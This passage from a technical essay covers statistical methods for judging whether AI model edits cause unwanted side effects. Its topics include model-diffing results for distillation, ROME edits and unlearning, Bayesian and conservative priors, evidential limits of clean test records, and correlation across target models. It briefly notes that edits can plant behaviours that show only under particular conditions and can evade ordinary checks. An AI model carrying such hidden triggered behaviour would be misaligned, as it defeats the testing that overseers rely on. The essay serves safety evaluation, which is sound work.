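Recovery was less complete within each run. On average, 65% of the contexts pointed to the right persona, with a range from 88% for someone who wants to influence the world to 10% for an opponent of LGBTQ rights, a role the model seldom played convincingly. Testing many contexts matters a great deal when a change shows up in only a few of them. Assuming that the contexts are independent and each has a 10% chance of identifying the persona, five contexts would have had only about a 40% chance of including one that did, while 35 have a chance of over 97%.

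Requiring only one match out of 35 hypotheses also makes a false recovery more likely. In a sample of 60 hypotheses, the judging model's answers agreed with those of each of two people about 80% of the time, roughly as often as the two people agreed with each other. If the model wrongly marked one hypothesis in 20 as a match, independently each time, 83% of runs would contain a false match. That hardly matters for personas that appeared in most contexts, but it makes the weakest results less certain. But a tester only needs to notice that something has changed, not name it correctly, and almost every context showed some validated difference.

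### What the search found in real interventions

Pope and colleagues then compared three modified models with their originals, using statements about personality and values, questions that invite common misconceptions, and unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. The table gives the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs.

| Change to the model | Personality and values (of 135) | Misconceptions (of 15) | Unfinished sentences (of 50) |
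|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 | 13 | 25 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 13 | 37 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Distillation trains one model on another's output. Here, a version of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. As expected, it reasoned step by step and stayed on the subject. It also presented itself more often as an AI under human supervision and was less willing to endorse harm, which are surprising effects of training on reasoning alone. Pope and colleagues suspect it picked up these tendencies from DeepSeek-R1 along with the reasoning.

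In the case most relevant to model editors, Pope and colleagues used ROME to insert ten facts, one after another, into Llama 3 8B. On a standard test of how likely the model is to say "Yes" or "No" to statements about its personality, the probabilities changed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points. But in longer answers, the edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits had named Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the city where a man died. The model also turned ordinary statements into items from psychological questionnaires, and it was more likely to justify harm or deception. A tester who relied on the yes-or-no test would probably have called this trial clean.

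In the third case, a version of Llama 2 7B had been through training meant to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter, a process called unlearning. The personality prompts showed no validated differences in any run, but the unfinished sentences did. On those, the model left more blanks and got more facts wrong about people and things. The effect was mild, but it shows that a clean result can depend on the choice of prompts.

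The results also depend on which model grades the answers. When Pope and colleagues replaced the grader, the average number of validated hypotheses for the ROME edits fell from 29 to 14 with one alternative and to 17 with another. The pipeline also examines short, typical answers, so it can easily miss rare failures.

The pipeline would need some changes before a tester could use it to decide whether a trial is clean. It reports the requested change along with the unwanted ones, and a validated difference may still be too small to matter. Its correction for multiple tests also allows up to a 5% chance of validating a hypothesis when the two models are identical. If one such false positive failed a trial, even a perfect editor would have almost no chance of 300 clean trials in a row at that rate. A tester could instead run the pipeline on a sample of edits, confirm its findings with new prompts,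 and add a fixed check for each real problem. At nine cents per hypothesis, testing all 200 hypotheses in the table would cost about $18 per edited model.

### Conspicuous changes and subtle ones

The perfect score on planted personas is weak evidence that the grader can detect subtler damage, because playing a character changes almost everything a model writes. When the grader compared one answer from the ordinary model with one from the model playing a persona, it scored them in the right order 94% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The figure was between 63% and 71% for the validated differences in the ROME-edited model and about 59% for the unlearned model.

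Small differences also take much more testing to find. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the grader's success rate in these comparisons and 50%. Pope and colleagues estimate the number of graded answers needed per hypothesis as

$$N \approx \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2}{3\Delta^2}$$

where $z_1$ reflects how strict the test is and $z_2$ how often it should succeed. At a strict threshold for 135 hypotheses and an 80% chance of success, a gap of 15 percentage points takes about 264 answers. A gap of 5 points takes nine times as many, about 2,400. Their own tests used between 80 and 400.

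An edit can also carry a behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, which ordinary checks may never trigger.

Testers should therefore measure sensitivity separately for each kind of damage they care about, and use the matching figure in the bound. Suppose the company plants 20 collapsed models and 20 that have lost a few percent of their refusals, and its checks catch all 20 of the first kind but only 6 of the second. The 95% lower bound on sensitivity to the lost refusals is 14%. The 300 clean trials would then put an upper bound of a little over 1% on the share of edits that cause collapse, but about 7% on the share that cause small losses of refusals.

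## Bayesian bounds: what the prior adds to a clean record

A confidence bound depends only on the trials, but as the example of 1,000 editors showed, a user who picks an editor with a clean record also needs to know how common good editors are. Bayesian inference includes this information through a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rate that the assessor chooses before seeing the trials. Updating the prior on the clean record gives a posterior, from which the assessor can calculate what people usually want to know, such as the probability that the failure rate is below 1%. The choice of prior strongly affects the result when the record contains no failures. The calculations below again assume independent trials and, unless stated otherwise, checks that catch every failure.

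### Updating a beta prior

The usual choice is a beta distribution, written Beta($a$, $b$), whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$, and it carries about as much information as having already seen $a$ failures in $a+b$ trials. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the chance of $n$ clean trials, $(1-p)^n$:

$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1} \times (1-p)^n = p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b+n-1}$$

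The result is Beta($a$, $b+n$), so $n$ clean trials simply add $n$ to $b$. A failure would add 1 to $a$ instead.

Someone who claims to know nothing about the editor might choose the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. MIT's *Some Further Notes on Bayesian Statistics* traces it to Laplace in 1774, or to Bayes ten years earlier. After 300 clean trials, this prior becomes a Beta(1, 301) posterior, and an assessor who started from it can say there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.99%, almost exactly the bound the rule of three gives.

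The main alternative is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which gives more weight to failure rates near 0 and near 100%. After 300 clean trials, its 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.64%, or about 1.9/n.

### Forecasting the next edits

Users care about the edits they are going to make, and the posterior gives a forecast for those too. Averaging the chance of $m$ clean edits, $(1-p)^m$, over the posterior from the uniform prior gives

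$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

For a single edit, this is Laplace's rule of succession, which Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives for coin flips. After 300 clean edits, the next one has a 1 in 302 chance of failing. The chance that the next 300 are all clean is about even, as Littlewood and Strigini found. The chance that the next 1,000 are all clean is 301/1,301, or 23%.

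The chance of 1,000 clean edits in a row is much higher than (301/302)^1,000, or 3.6%, which assumes the failure rate equals its average of 1 in 302. The rate might well be far below that average, and most of the chance of a long clean run comes from those low rates.

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that the rule of three bounds the average number of failures, while the actual number varies around that average. Some people overlook this and, after 300 clean trials, take 3 as a reasonable upper limit for the number of failures in the next 300. Under the uniform prior, the chance of at most three failures in those 300 trials is about 94%, and the chance of at most four is about 97%. Tuyl and colleagues therefore suggest a "Rule of Four" for future failures.

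The forecast also requires fewer clean trials than the confidence bound. After 300 clean trials, a user who can tolerate a 5% chance of any failure could make 15 edits under the uniform prior, compared with five using the 1% bound. For 1,000 edits, the forecast requires 18,999 clean trials and the bound requires 58,404. The larger number gives 95% confidence that the risk of any failure is at most 5%, while the smaller one only brings the average risk down to 5%. The larger number is therefore better for a user who wants protection against a record that is clean by luck.

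### The dispute over priors

With the Jeffreys prior, the chance that the next 1,000 edits are all clean is 48%, about twice the 23% from the uniform prior. That is a large difference for two priors that are both meant to represent ignorance. With many failures in the record, the two would give nearly the same answer.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that an analysis using such default priors isn't objective. Shrinking both $a$ and $b$ towards zero together makes the upper bound as small as one likes, however few the trials. They also find the defaults implausible, since each assigns half its probability to failure rates above 50%. An assessor should instead work out a prior from what is already known. For a model editor, that could include measured side-effect rates from similar editors.

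Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on scans. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's reaction rate. For their prior, they assume that the new agent's expected rate is 0.15%, the same as the old one's, with a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.75%. The distribution Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both assumptions. After the 167 patients, the expected rate falls to 0.022% and the upper bound is 0.11%.

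Besides those two beliefs, the fitted curve, Beta(0.042, 27.96), implies a third that nobody stated, which is that the reaction rate has a 50% chance of being below about one in 700 million. Beta(1, 666), a prior with the same average, gives an upper bound of 0.36% after the same 167 patients, more than three times the bound from the fitted curve.

Setting $a$ below 1 causes the problem, because the prior density then rises towards infinity as the failure rate approaches zero. The prior therefore strongly favours tiny failure rates before anyone has run a trial, and a clean record reinforces that. The Jeffreys prior has the same feature in a milder form. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen compared the usual priors for zero events in *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008), and their 2009 article favours the uniform prior among the defaults. *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial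 Model* (Tuyl, 2017) defends the uniform prior again for problems with more than two outcomes, where a proposed "overall objective" prior proves inadequate when some counts are zero.

The uniform prior is the better default for a safety claim about an editor because it gives the higher bound on the failure rate. An assessor with real knowledge of that rate should use the knowledge to set the prior, but should also check how much probability the fitted prior puts on extremely low rates.

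Winkler and colleagues also object to upper bounds in general. Casey, a co-author's newborn daughter, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the false-positive rate at 0.023%, which gives Casey a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Their own prior led to an average false-positive rate of 0.007% and a 5.3% chance. Using a high false-positive rate to be cautious therefore made the disorder look less likely than it was. They recommend being "candid" instead of conservative, by reporting the full posterior and using whichever feature of it the decision requires.

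A tester could make the same mistake with false alarms. Suppose 300 comparisons of an unedited model with itself raise no alarm, and then an edit raises one. Assume that 1% of edits cause unwanted changes and that the checks catch them all. If the tester takes the 1% upper bound as the false-alarm rate, the chance that this edit caused unwanted changes is about 50%. If the tester instead uses 0.33%, the average rate that the uniform prior gives after 300 clean comparisons, the chance is about 75%.

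### Belief that the editor never fails

These priors all give zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, because each spreads its probability over a continuous range. But a rate of zero is sometimes a reasonable possibility. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes an expert who reasons that a system's makers may have got it completely right, because it has a simple job, a simple design and some formal verification. That argument could apply to an editor that makes only the gated edits described earlier, but it is much harder to make for an AI agent whose route varies.

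Suppose an assessor gives a 10% probability to the editor never causing an unwanted change. After $n$ clean trials, that probability becomes

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,A}$$

where $A$ is the average chance that an editor with some other failure rate would have produced the same record. If the other 90% is spread uniformly from 0 to 100%, $A$ is $1/(n+1)$. Three hundred clean trials then raise the probability of a perfect editor from 10% to 97%. If the other 90% all sits at a failure rate of 0.1%, $A$ is $0.999^{300}$, or 74%, and the same record raises the probability only to 13%.

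The 97% comes from assuming that imperfect editors fail very often. Under the uniform distribution, an imperfect editor fails half the time on average, so it would almost never pass 300 trials without a failure. An assessor might choose this distribution because it seems pessimistic before testing, but Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call this conservatism "deceptive" because it makes confidence grow very quickly once the trials come back clean. In practice, users mostly have to worry about imperfect editors that fail rarely.

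The forecasts differ just as much. The chance that the next 1,000 edits are all clean is 98% with the uniform remainder and 45% with the remainder at 0.1%. The assessor cannot use a clean record, however long, to determine which remainder is right.

### Taking the least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this problem. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that gives the claim the least support. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) formally defines this support as the lowest posterior probability of the claim over all the priors that fit.

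The method grew partly out of the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that the evidence for its protection software supported a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per use. The regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 after a review found that this was enough for the plant as a whole. According to Bishop and colleagues, some of the reasoning at the time was that being fairly confident in the stricter figure justified treating the looser one as certain. The researchers set out to find when that reasoning is valid.

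Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system's failure rate is at most 0.05%. Before any testing, the least favourable prior puts 99% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 0.05% and 1% on a failure rate of 100%, so the chance that the next use fails could be as high as 1.05%. A single clean use rules out the 100% rate, and after 50 clean uses that bound falls to 0.057%. Bishop and colleagues proved that the least favourable prior for this question always puts its probability on only two rates, which makes it easy to find.

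Strigini and Povyakalo apply the method to the forecast for many future uses, starting from a belief that the system may be perfect. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of a zero failure rate. The least favourable prior puts all the remaining probability at a single rate $q$, and the forecast is

$$\frac{\alpha + (1-\alpha)(1-q)^{n+m}}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)(1-q)^{n}}$$

For the company's editor, with $\alpha = 10\%$, $n = 300$ and $m = 1{,}000$, the forecast is 91% if $q$ is 0.01%, because even an imperfect editor would probably get through 1,000 edits. If $q$ is 1%, the forecast is 69%, because an imperfect editor would probably have failed during the 300 trials. The forecast is lowest, at 25%, when $q$ is 0.28%. An imperfect editor with that failure rate has a fair chance of passing the 300 trials but would almost certainly fail in the next 1,000 edits.

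| Prior probability that the editor never fails | Next 20 edits all clean | Next 300 | Next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | at least 93% | at least 48% | at least 25% |
| 50% | at least 98% | at least 83% | at least 69% |
| 90% | at least 99.7% | at least 97% | at least 95% |

The top row is close to the uniform prior's forecasts of 94%, 50% and 23%. Over longer runs, the uniform prior's forecast keeps falling towards zero, but the worst-case forecast never drops below $\alpha$. A high forecast for 1,000 edits therefore has to come mostly from the belief in perfection, because 300 trials can raise the forecast only to a limited extent.

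The least favourable prior for one question can be far too optimistic for another. The prior behind the 25% forecast puts all its probability on failure rates of 0 and 0.28%, so it gives a 100% probability that the failure rate is at most 1%. The least favourable prior for that question puts the remainder just above 1%, which lowers the probability to 69%.

### How prior confidence changes the number of trials

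Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. They asked how many miles a car must drive without a death before an assessor can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study had used an ordinary confidence bound to put the answer at 275 million miles.

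Zhao and colleagues started from an assessor's prior confidence that the car met an engineering goal, a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. At 90% confidence, 69 million miles of testing were enough, while at 10% the car needed 476 million. A conservative method can thus require less testing than a standard one, because it includes evidence that the standard method leaves out.

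The same formula works for an editor. Suppose the claimed rate is 1% and the makers were aiming for 0.01%. If $\theta$ is the prior confidence that they achieved this, then after $n$ clean trials the lowest probability that the failure rate is at most 1% is

$$\frac{0.9999^n\,\theta}{0.9999^n\,\theta + 0.99^n\,(1-\theta)}$$

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 76 clean trials to reach 95%, while one who starts with 10% needs 517. The zero-failure test, which uses no prior, requires 299. The company's 300 trials would bring an assessor who started at even odds to at least 95%, but would bring one who started at 10% only to 69%.

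Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles are needed to support a bound of about four fatal events per billion miles after one has already occurred. Classical statistics required 243 million miles, while their method required 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. If an assessor had believed that an editor might be perfect, a single real failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. The forecast then depends entirely on the part of the prior that the assessor said least about. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic, because people who see a supposedly fault-free product fail usually withdraw it and look for the fault.

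### Is the pessimism justified?

Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be too conservative. If an expert says only that the failure rate is probably below 0.05%, the method can never support a lower figure, however long the clean record grows, because the least favourable prior puts no probability below 0.05%. Zhao and colleagues' method likewise can't support a figure below the engineering goal. Most experts would surely revise their view further after a million clean uses. Bishop and colleagues address this by adding a belief that the rate may be exactly zero. If the expert gives that a 10% probability, and is 99% confident in the 0.05% figure as before, the worst-case chance of failure on the next use falls to 0.042% after 1,000 clean uses. If the expert gives it a 90% probability, the chance falls to 0.003%.

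Strigini and Povyakalo call erring towards pessimism "a two-edged sword", since it avoids dangerous mistakes but may leave a prediction too weak to use. Winkler and colleagues would presumably object more strongly. Nobody believes that an editor's failure rate must be either 0 or 0.28%, so a forecast based on that prior doesn't express anyone's real opinion. Pessimism about the editor is also harmful if it means rejecting a good editor and leaving a dangerous model unrepaired.

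The method is more useful as a check on an ordinary Bayesian analysis. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relates it to robust Bayesian analysis, which studies how much conclusions change when the inputs do. If an assessor's preferred prior gives a 98% chance of 1,000 clean edits and the least favourable prior gives 25%, most of the optimism comes from details of the preferred prior that the assessor may be unable to defend. Adding defensible beliefs narrows the gap, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the conservative answer converges to the ordinary one as the assessor specifies the prior more fully.

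A figure such as 10% still has to come from somewhere. Strigini and Povyakalo note that experts tend to judge probabilities well only when they get regular feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An organisation could look at how many of its earlier products turned out to be fault-free, but even a long trouble-free life doesn't prove that a product had no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest replacing the belief in a zero failure rate with a belief in a very low one, which gives nearly the same forecast if the rate is low enough compared with the number of edits. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test the theory that derives a conservative prediction from confidence in fault-freeness. AI agents that edit models do not yet have a record long enough to support such confidence.

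### How strong the evidence is without a prior

People who disagree about the prior can still agree on how far the record should move them. An editor that never fails is certain to produce $n$ clean trials, so the record favours a failure rate of zero over a rate of $p$ by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)^n} = (1-p)^{-n}$$

This factor is a likelihood ratio, so you multiply the odds before the trials by it to get the odds afterwards. The last column below shows its effect for someone who starts out 10% confident that the rate is zero and 90% confident that it is the rate in the first column.

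| Failure rate compared with zero | Likelihood ratio from 300 clean trials | Belief in zero, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 69% |
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 1.35 | 13% |
| 0.01% | 1.03 | 10.3% |

If the checks catch only half of all unwanted changes, the ratio for a failure rate of 1% drops from 20 to 4.5.

Eddings, in a letter published with *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (2002), recommended reporting these likelihood ratios. A "support interval" contains every failure rate that makes the clean record at least some fraction, such as one eighth, as likely as the best-fitting rate does, which is zero. For 300 clean trials, the interval extends to 0.69% with a threshold of one eighth and to 1.15% with a threshold of one thirty-second. The exact 95% confidence bound corresponds to a threshold of one twentieth. In their reply,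 Winkler and colleagues agreed that experimenters should report the likelihoods, but added that most people have a decision to make and need a posterior. They want experimenters to commit to a prior and show how the results change under other reasonable priors.

### Kaur's limit

Kaur asks how much evidence a clean result could provide on a fixed testing budget, and calls the largest possible shift in the odds the "evidential ceiling". For rare failures the ceiling is very low, as the earlier comparisons of failure rates showed. Rescoring or combining the same results can't raise it, because no calculation can add information to what the trials produced. A stricter definition of failure can help by making failures more common, but a clean result is then better evidence about mild damage than about the rare catastrophe.

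In Kaur's formula, the factor by which the record must favour a good system over a bad one is the harm from accepting a bad system, divided by the harm from wrongly delaying a good one, times the prior odds that the system is bad. Suppose a user considers accepting a bad editor 100 times as harmful as delaying a good one, and thinks the editor is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% (bad) or 0.5% (good). The record must then favour the lower rate by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean trials. For the same factor, distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% takes 9,204 trials, and distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes 92,097.

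Kaur also compares a clean record of 300 trials with a record of one failure in 300, using two candidate failure rates, one twice the other. The clean record is stronger evidence when the higher rate is above about 0.23%, and the single failure is stronger when it is below that. For example, 300 clean trials favour 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of 1.16, while one failure in 300 favours 0.1% over 0.05% by a factor of about 1.7. As the rates get smaller, the first factor approaches 1 and the second approaches 2. Someone worried about very rare damage should therefore expect to learn little from another clean trial, but should take any failure seriously.

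Kaur's limit applies to trials that fail as rarely as ordinary use does. A skilled search for failures can provide much stronger evidence if it usually breaks bad systems and seldom breaks acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a search breaks 90% of bad systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so one search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If bad systems failed on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence. But if the search broke 85% of acceptable systems, finding nothing would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

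To find out whether a search is informative, the tester has to run it on editors known to be bad and on editors known to be acceptable, and estimate how often it breaks each kind. A high success rate at breaking systems is not enough. Each complete search counts as one trial, even if it tries hundreds of requests, because the searcher chooses each request based on the earlier results.

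## Pooling trials from several target models

The company's 300 clean edits came from six target models, and so far the calculations have treated them as 300 independent trials. Whether they are independent depends on what makes an edit fail. If every edit has the same small chance of failing, whichever model it changes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. But suppose each model either tolerates the editor, so that no edit harms it, or doesn't, so that every edit does. The first edit on a model then settles the matter, and the other 49 add nothing. The company has only six observations, and the upper bound on the share of bad models is

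$$1-0.05^{1/6} \approx 39\%$$

The bound of about 1% still holds for the average failure rate of the six tested models, however much they differ, if edits on each model are independent given that model's failure rate. As with requests of varying difficulty, a clean record limits the average failure rate over what the trials included. That is enough for someone who plans to edit only those six models, in equal numbers. Most users have some other model, and even if it is of the same kind, they need to know how much the failure rate varies from model to model.

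### What correlation within models costs

The usual measure of this variation is the intraclass correlation, written $\rho$. It is the share of the total variance in outcomes that lies between models:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}_\text{between}}{\text{Var}_\text{between}+\text{Var}_\text{within}}$$

If all models have the same failure rate, $\rho$ is 0. If each model always fails or never does, $\rho$ is 1. The design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys, is the factor by which such clustering inflates the variance of an average. With $m$ edits on each model, it is

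$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. For 50 edits per model and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 5.9, so the 300 trials are equivalent to about 51 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 6%.

A design effect of this size is not unusual. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258 and the design effect was also 5.9, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407. The US health statistics agency does not publish any proportion with an effective sample size below 30, according to CDC's *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey*. At $\rho = 0.2$, the company's 300 trials would fall below that cutoff, with an effective sample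 size of 28.

The 6% is an approximation. Kaur points out that the design effect describes the variance of an average, so putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent trials is a heuristic. Kaur recommends reporting both the exact bound for the actual number of trials and a bound from a model of the dependence, such as a beta-binomial model, in which each target model's failure rate comes from a beta distribution. For six models with 50 clean edits each and $\rho = 0.1$, the beta-binomial bound is 2.9%, about half the approximate figure.

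The two differ because $\rho$ measures how much models vary but not how. All three populations below have a correlation of 0.1, and each has the highest average failure rate that the clean record allows:

| How the models differ | Upper bound on the average failure rate |
|---|---|
| One model in 900 fails on every edit, and the rest fail on 1% of edits | 1.1% |
| Failure rates follow a beta distribution | 2.9% |
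| 39% of models fail on 15% of edits, and the rest never fail | 6.1% |

The first and last rows are the extremes for this correlation. The design-effect shortcut gives a result close to the worst case here, so it's a reasonable choice for someone who wants to be cautious and doesn't know how the models differ.

### A clean record cannot reveal the correlation

Survey statisticians normally estimate the design effect from their own data. The formula in Franco (2014) divides the estimated variance of a proportion $\hat p$ by $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$, the variance $\hat p$ would have in a simple random sample. If no trial failed, $\hat p$ is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Results from six models with no failures look the same whether $\rho$ is 0 or 1.

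The value must therefore come from elsewhere. People who plan vaccination surveys face the same problem, so *A Murmuration of Survey Sample Size Planning Parameters* (Rhoda, Clary and colleagues, 2021) collected correlations from many recent surveys for them to use. Nobody seems to have done this for model editors. The closest substitute is Yang and colleagues' published count of collapses for ROME. Their figures for three models imply a $\rho$ of about 0.001 and a design effect of only 1.04 for 50 edits per model.

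That is encouraging, but it comes from one editor and three models. GPT-J collapsed about four times as often as Llama2-7b, which would matter to anyone choosing between them, yet $\rho$ was tiny because neither model collapsed often. $\rho$ can be high only if some models fail on a large share of edits.

The correlation between trials on the same model may differ with the severity of the damage. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) measured clustering in scores for sentences from 946 documents. Sampling whole documents instead of separate sentences cut the effective sample size by a factor of 3.1 at a threshold that one sentence in five exceeded, but by only 1.6 at a threshold that one in 20 exceeded. If editing damage followed the same pattern, a correlation measured on minor damage would overstate the correlation for severe damage. It might not follow that pattern, because severe damage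 could come from a quirk that makes a few models very fragile.

A company should at least report how many edits it ran on each model, so that users can try several values of $\rho$. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures from AI developers, and none reported the dependence between trials.

### From six models to a seventh

To forecast how the editor will do on an untested model, an assessor has to assume something about how that model relates to the tested ones, and the usual assumption is exchangeability. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) defines it for medical studies as a judgement that the effects may differ but that nobody can tell beforehand which will be larger. Formally, the assessor's joint probability distribution for the effects stays the same however the labels are shuffled. For an editor, this means the assessor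 expects the failure rates on seven models to be similar but has no reason to think any particular one is the most likely to fail. If one model is ten times larger than the rest and the assessor thinks size matters, the seven are not exchangeable, though they may still be after adjusting for size.

Exchangeability leads to a hierarchical model with three levels. At the bottom level, edits on model $i$ fail independently at rate $p_i$, so the chance of 50 clean edits is $(1-p_i)^{50}$. At the middle level, each $p_i$ is drawn from a distribution of failure rates that all such models share. The assessor doesn't know this distribution, so the top level is a prior for its average and spread. Updating this prior on the clean record gives a forecast for the seventh model.

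The alternatives are to pool everything or to pool nothing. Without pooling, each tested model has its own 50 clean edits and its own bound of 5.8%. A Norwegian livestock survey, *No indication of Coxiella burnetii infection in Norwegian farmed ruminants*, took this approach when every sample tested negative. Its upper limit on the share of infected herds was 0.12% for dairy cattle but 12% for beef cattle. Separate limits show how thin the evidence on beef herds is, but for an editor they would give no forecast for a seventh model.

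Medical researchers face the same choice in basket trials, which test one drug on patients with several types of tumour. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* warns that if the drug's effect varies, full pooling gives biased estimates dominated by the tumour types that enrolled the most patients. In one trial, the groups ranged from 4 to 26 patients. Hierarchical models are a compromise between pooling the groups and analysing them separately. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2023) notes that borrowing information between groups can improve precision, but can also bias the estimates and raise error rates. Similarly, a target model that is easily damaged by editing will look safer than it is if its estimate borrows from five models that are rarely damaged.

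### The average model and the next one

Even perfect knowledge of the average failure rate would not tell a user what to expect from one particular model. Higgins and colleagues made this point about meta-analysis, where researchers often report only the average effect and its confidence interval. They proposed adding a prediction interval for the true effect in a new study. With $k$ studies, an estimated average $\hat\mu$ and an estimated variance between studies $\hat\tau^2$, it is

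$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\text{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}$$

where $t_{k-2}$ is a multiplier from the t-distribution that grows as the number of studies shrinks. More data can make the standard error as small as one likes, but $\tau^2$ describes real differences between studies, and no amount of data will shrink it.

The two intervals can lead to different conclusions. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, reanalysed seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine. On average, the drug improved patients' scores on a 60-point depression scale by 3.57 points more than a placebo did, with a confidence interval from 2.17 to 4.97. The widest prediction interval ran from an improvement of 8.1 points to a worsening of 0.94. So the drug works on average, but in a new group of similar patients it might do no better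 than a placebo, or do worse.

Seven studies are too few for a reliable prediction interval, because a researcher can't tell what share of true effects a single interval covers. In simulations with five studies that differed a lot, Mátrai and colleagues found that the best method's intervals covered 95% of true effects on average. But about 60% of the intervals covered more than 99%, and a few covered only 20% to 60%.

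A record without failures is even harder to pool, because the estimated variance between models is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events* (2018) found in simulations that the standard calculations broke down more often as more studies had no events in at least one treatment group. When no model has any failures, the variance between models has to come from the prior.

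The table shows how much this matters if failure rates follow a beta distribution across models. The last two columns also assume that every average rate was equally likely before the trials.

| Assumed $\rho$ | 95% upper bound on the average rate | Chance that one edit on a seventh model fails | Chance that 50 edits on it are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.33% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 1.2% | 0.41% | 86% |
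| 0.1 | 2.9% | 0.95% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 3.6% | 86% |
| 1 | 39% | 12.5% | 88% |

The bound and the forecast for a single edit both rise almost fortyfold from the top row to the bottom, and the company's data give no reason to prefer one row over another. But the last column hardly changes. All six models completed 50 edits without a failure, and the chance that a seventh will do the same is about six in seven whatever $\rho$ is. If the seventh model does have failures, the number depends on $\rho$. At $\rho = 0$, probably only one of the 50 edits would fail, while at $\rho = 1$ all 50 would.

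A user who plans about 50 edits on one new model can therefore use this record to estimate a roughly one in seven chance of trouble, without first settling the value of $\rho$. The estimate still depends on the prior for the average rate and on the assumption that the new model is exchangeable with the previous six.

Evidence from other editors could narrow the choice of $\rho$. Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, report that hierarchical methods using data from similar equipment often give more accurate results than priors meant to express ignorance. Medicine has far more of this evidence, but predictions based on it can still be very uncertain. *Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses* combined many past meta-analyses to predict the variance between studies in a new one. The median prediction was 0.03, but the 95% range ran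 from 0.0002 to 5.16.

### When clean trials lower confidence

Instead of choosing a value of $\rho$, an assessor could believe that the trials are probably independent but admit some doubt. Salako and Zhao worked out what follows from this in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They use a model in which each test fails with probability $x$, but a failure follows another failure with probability $\lambda$. The chance of $n$ clean tests in a row is

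$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

If $\lambda = x$, the tests are independent and this reduces to $(1-x)^n$. If $\lambda = 1$, every test has the same outcome as the first, so the chance of passing them all is $1-x$ however many there are. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 uses would then have about a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

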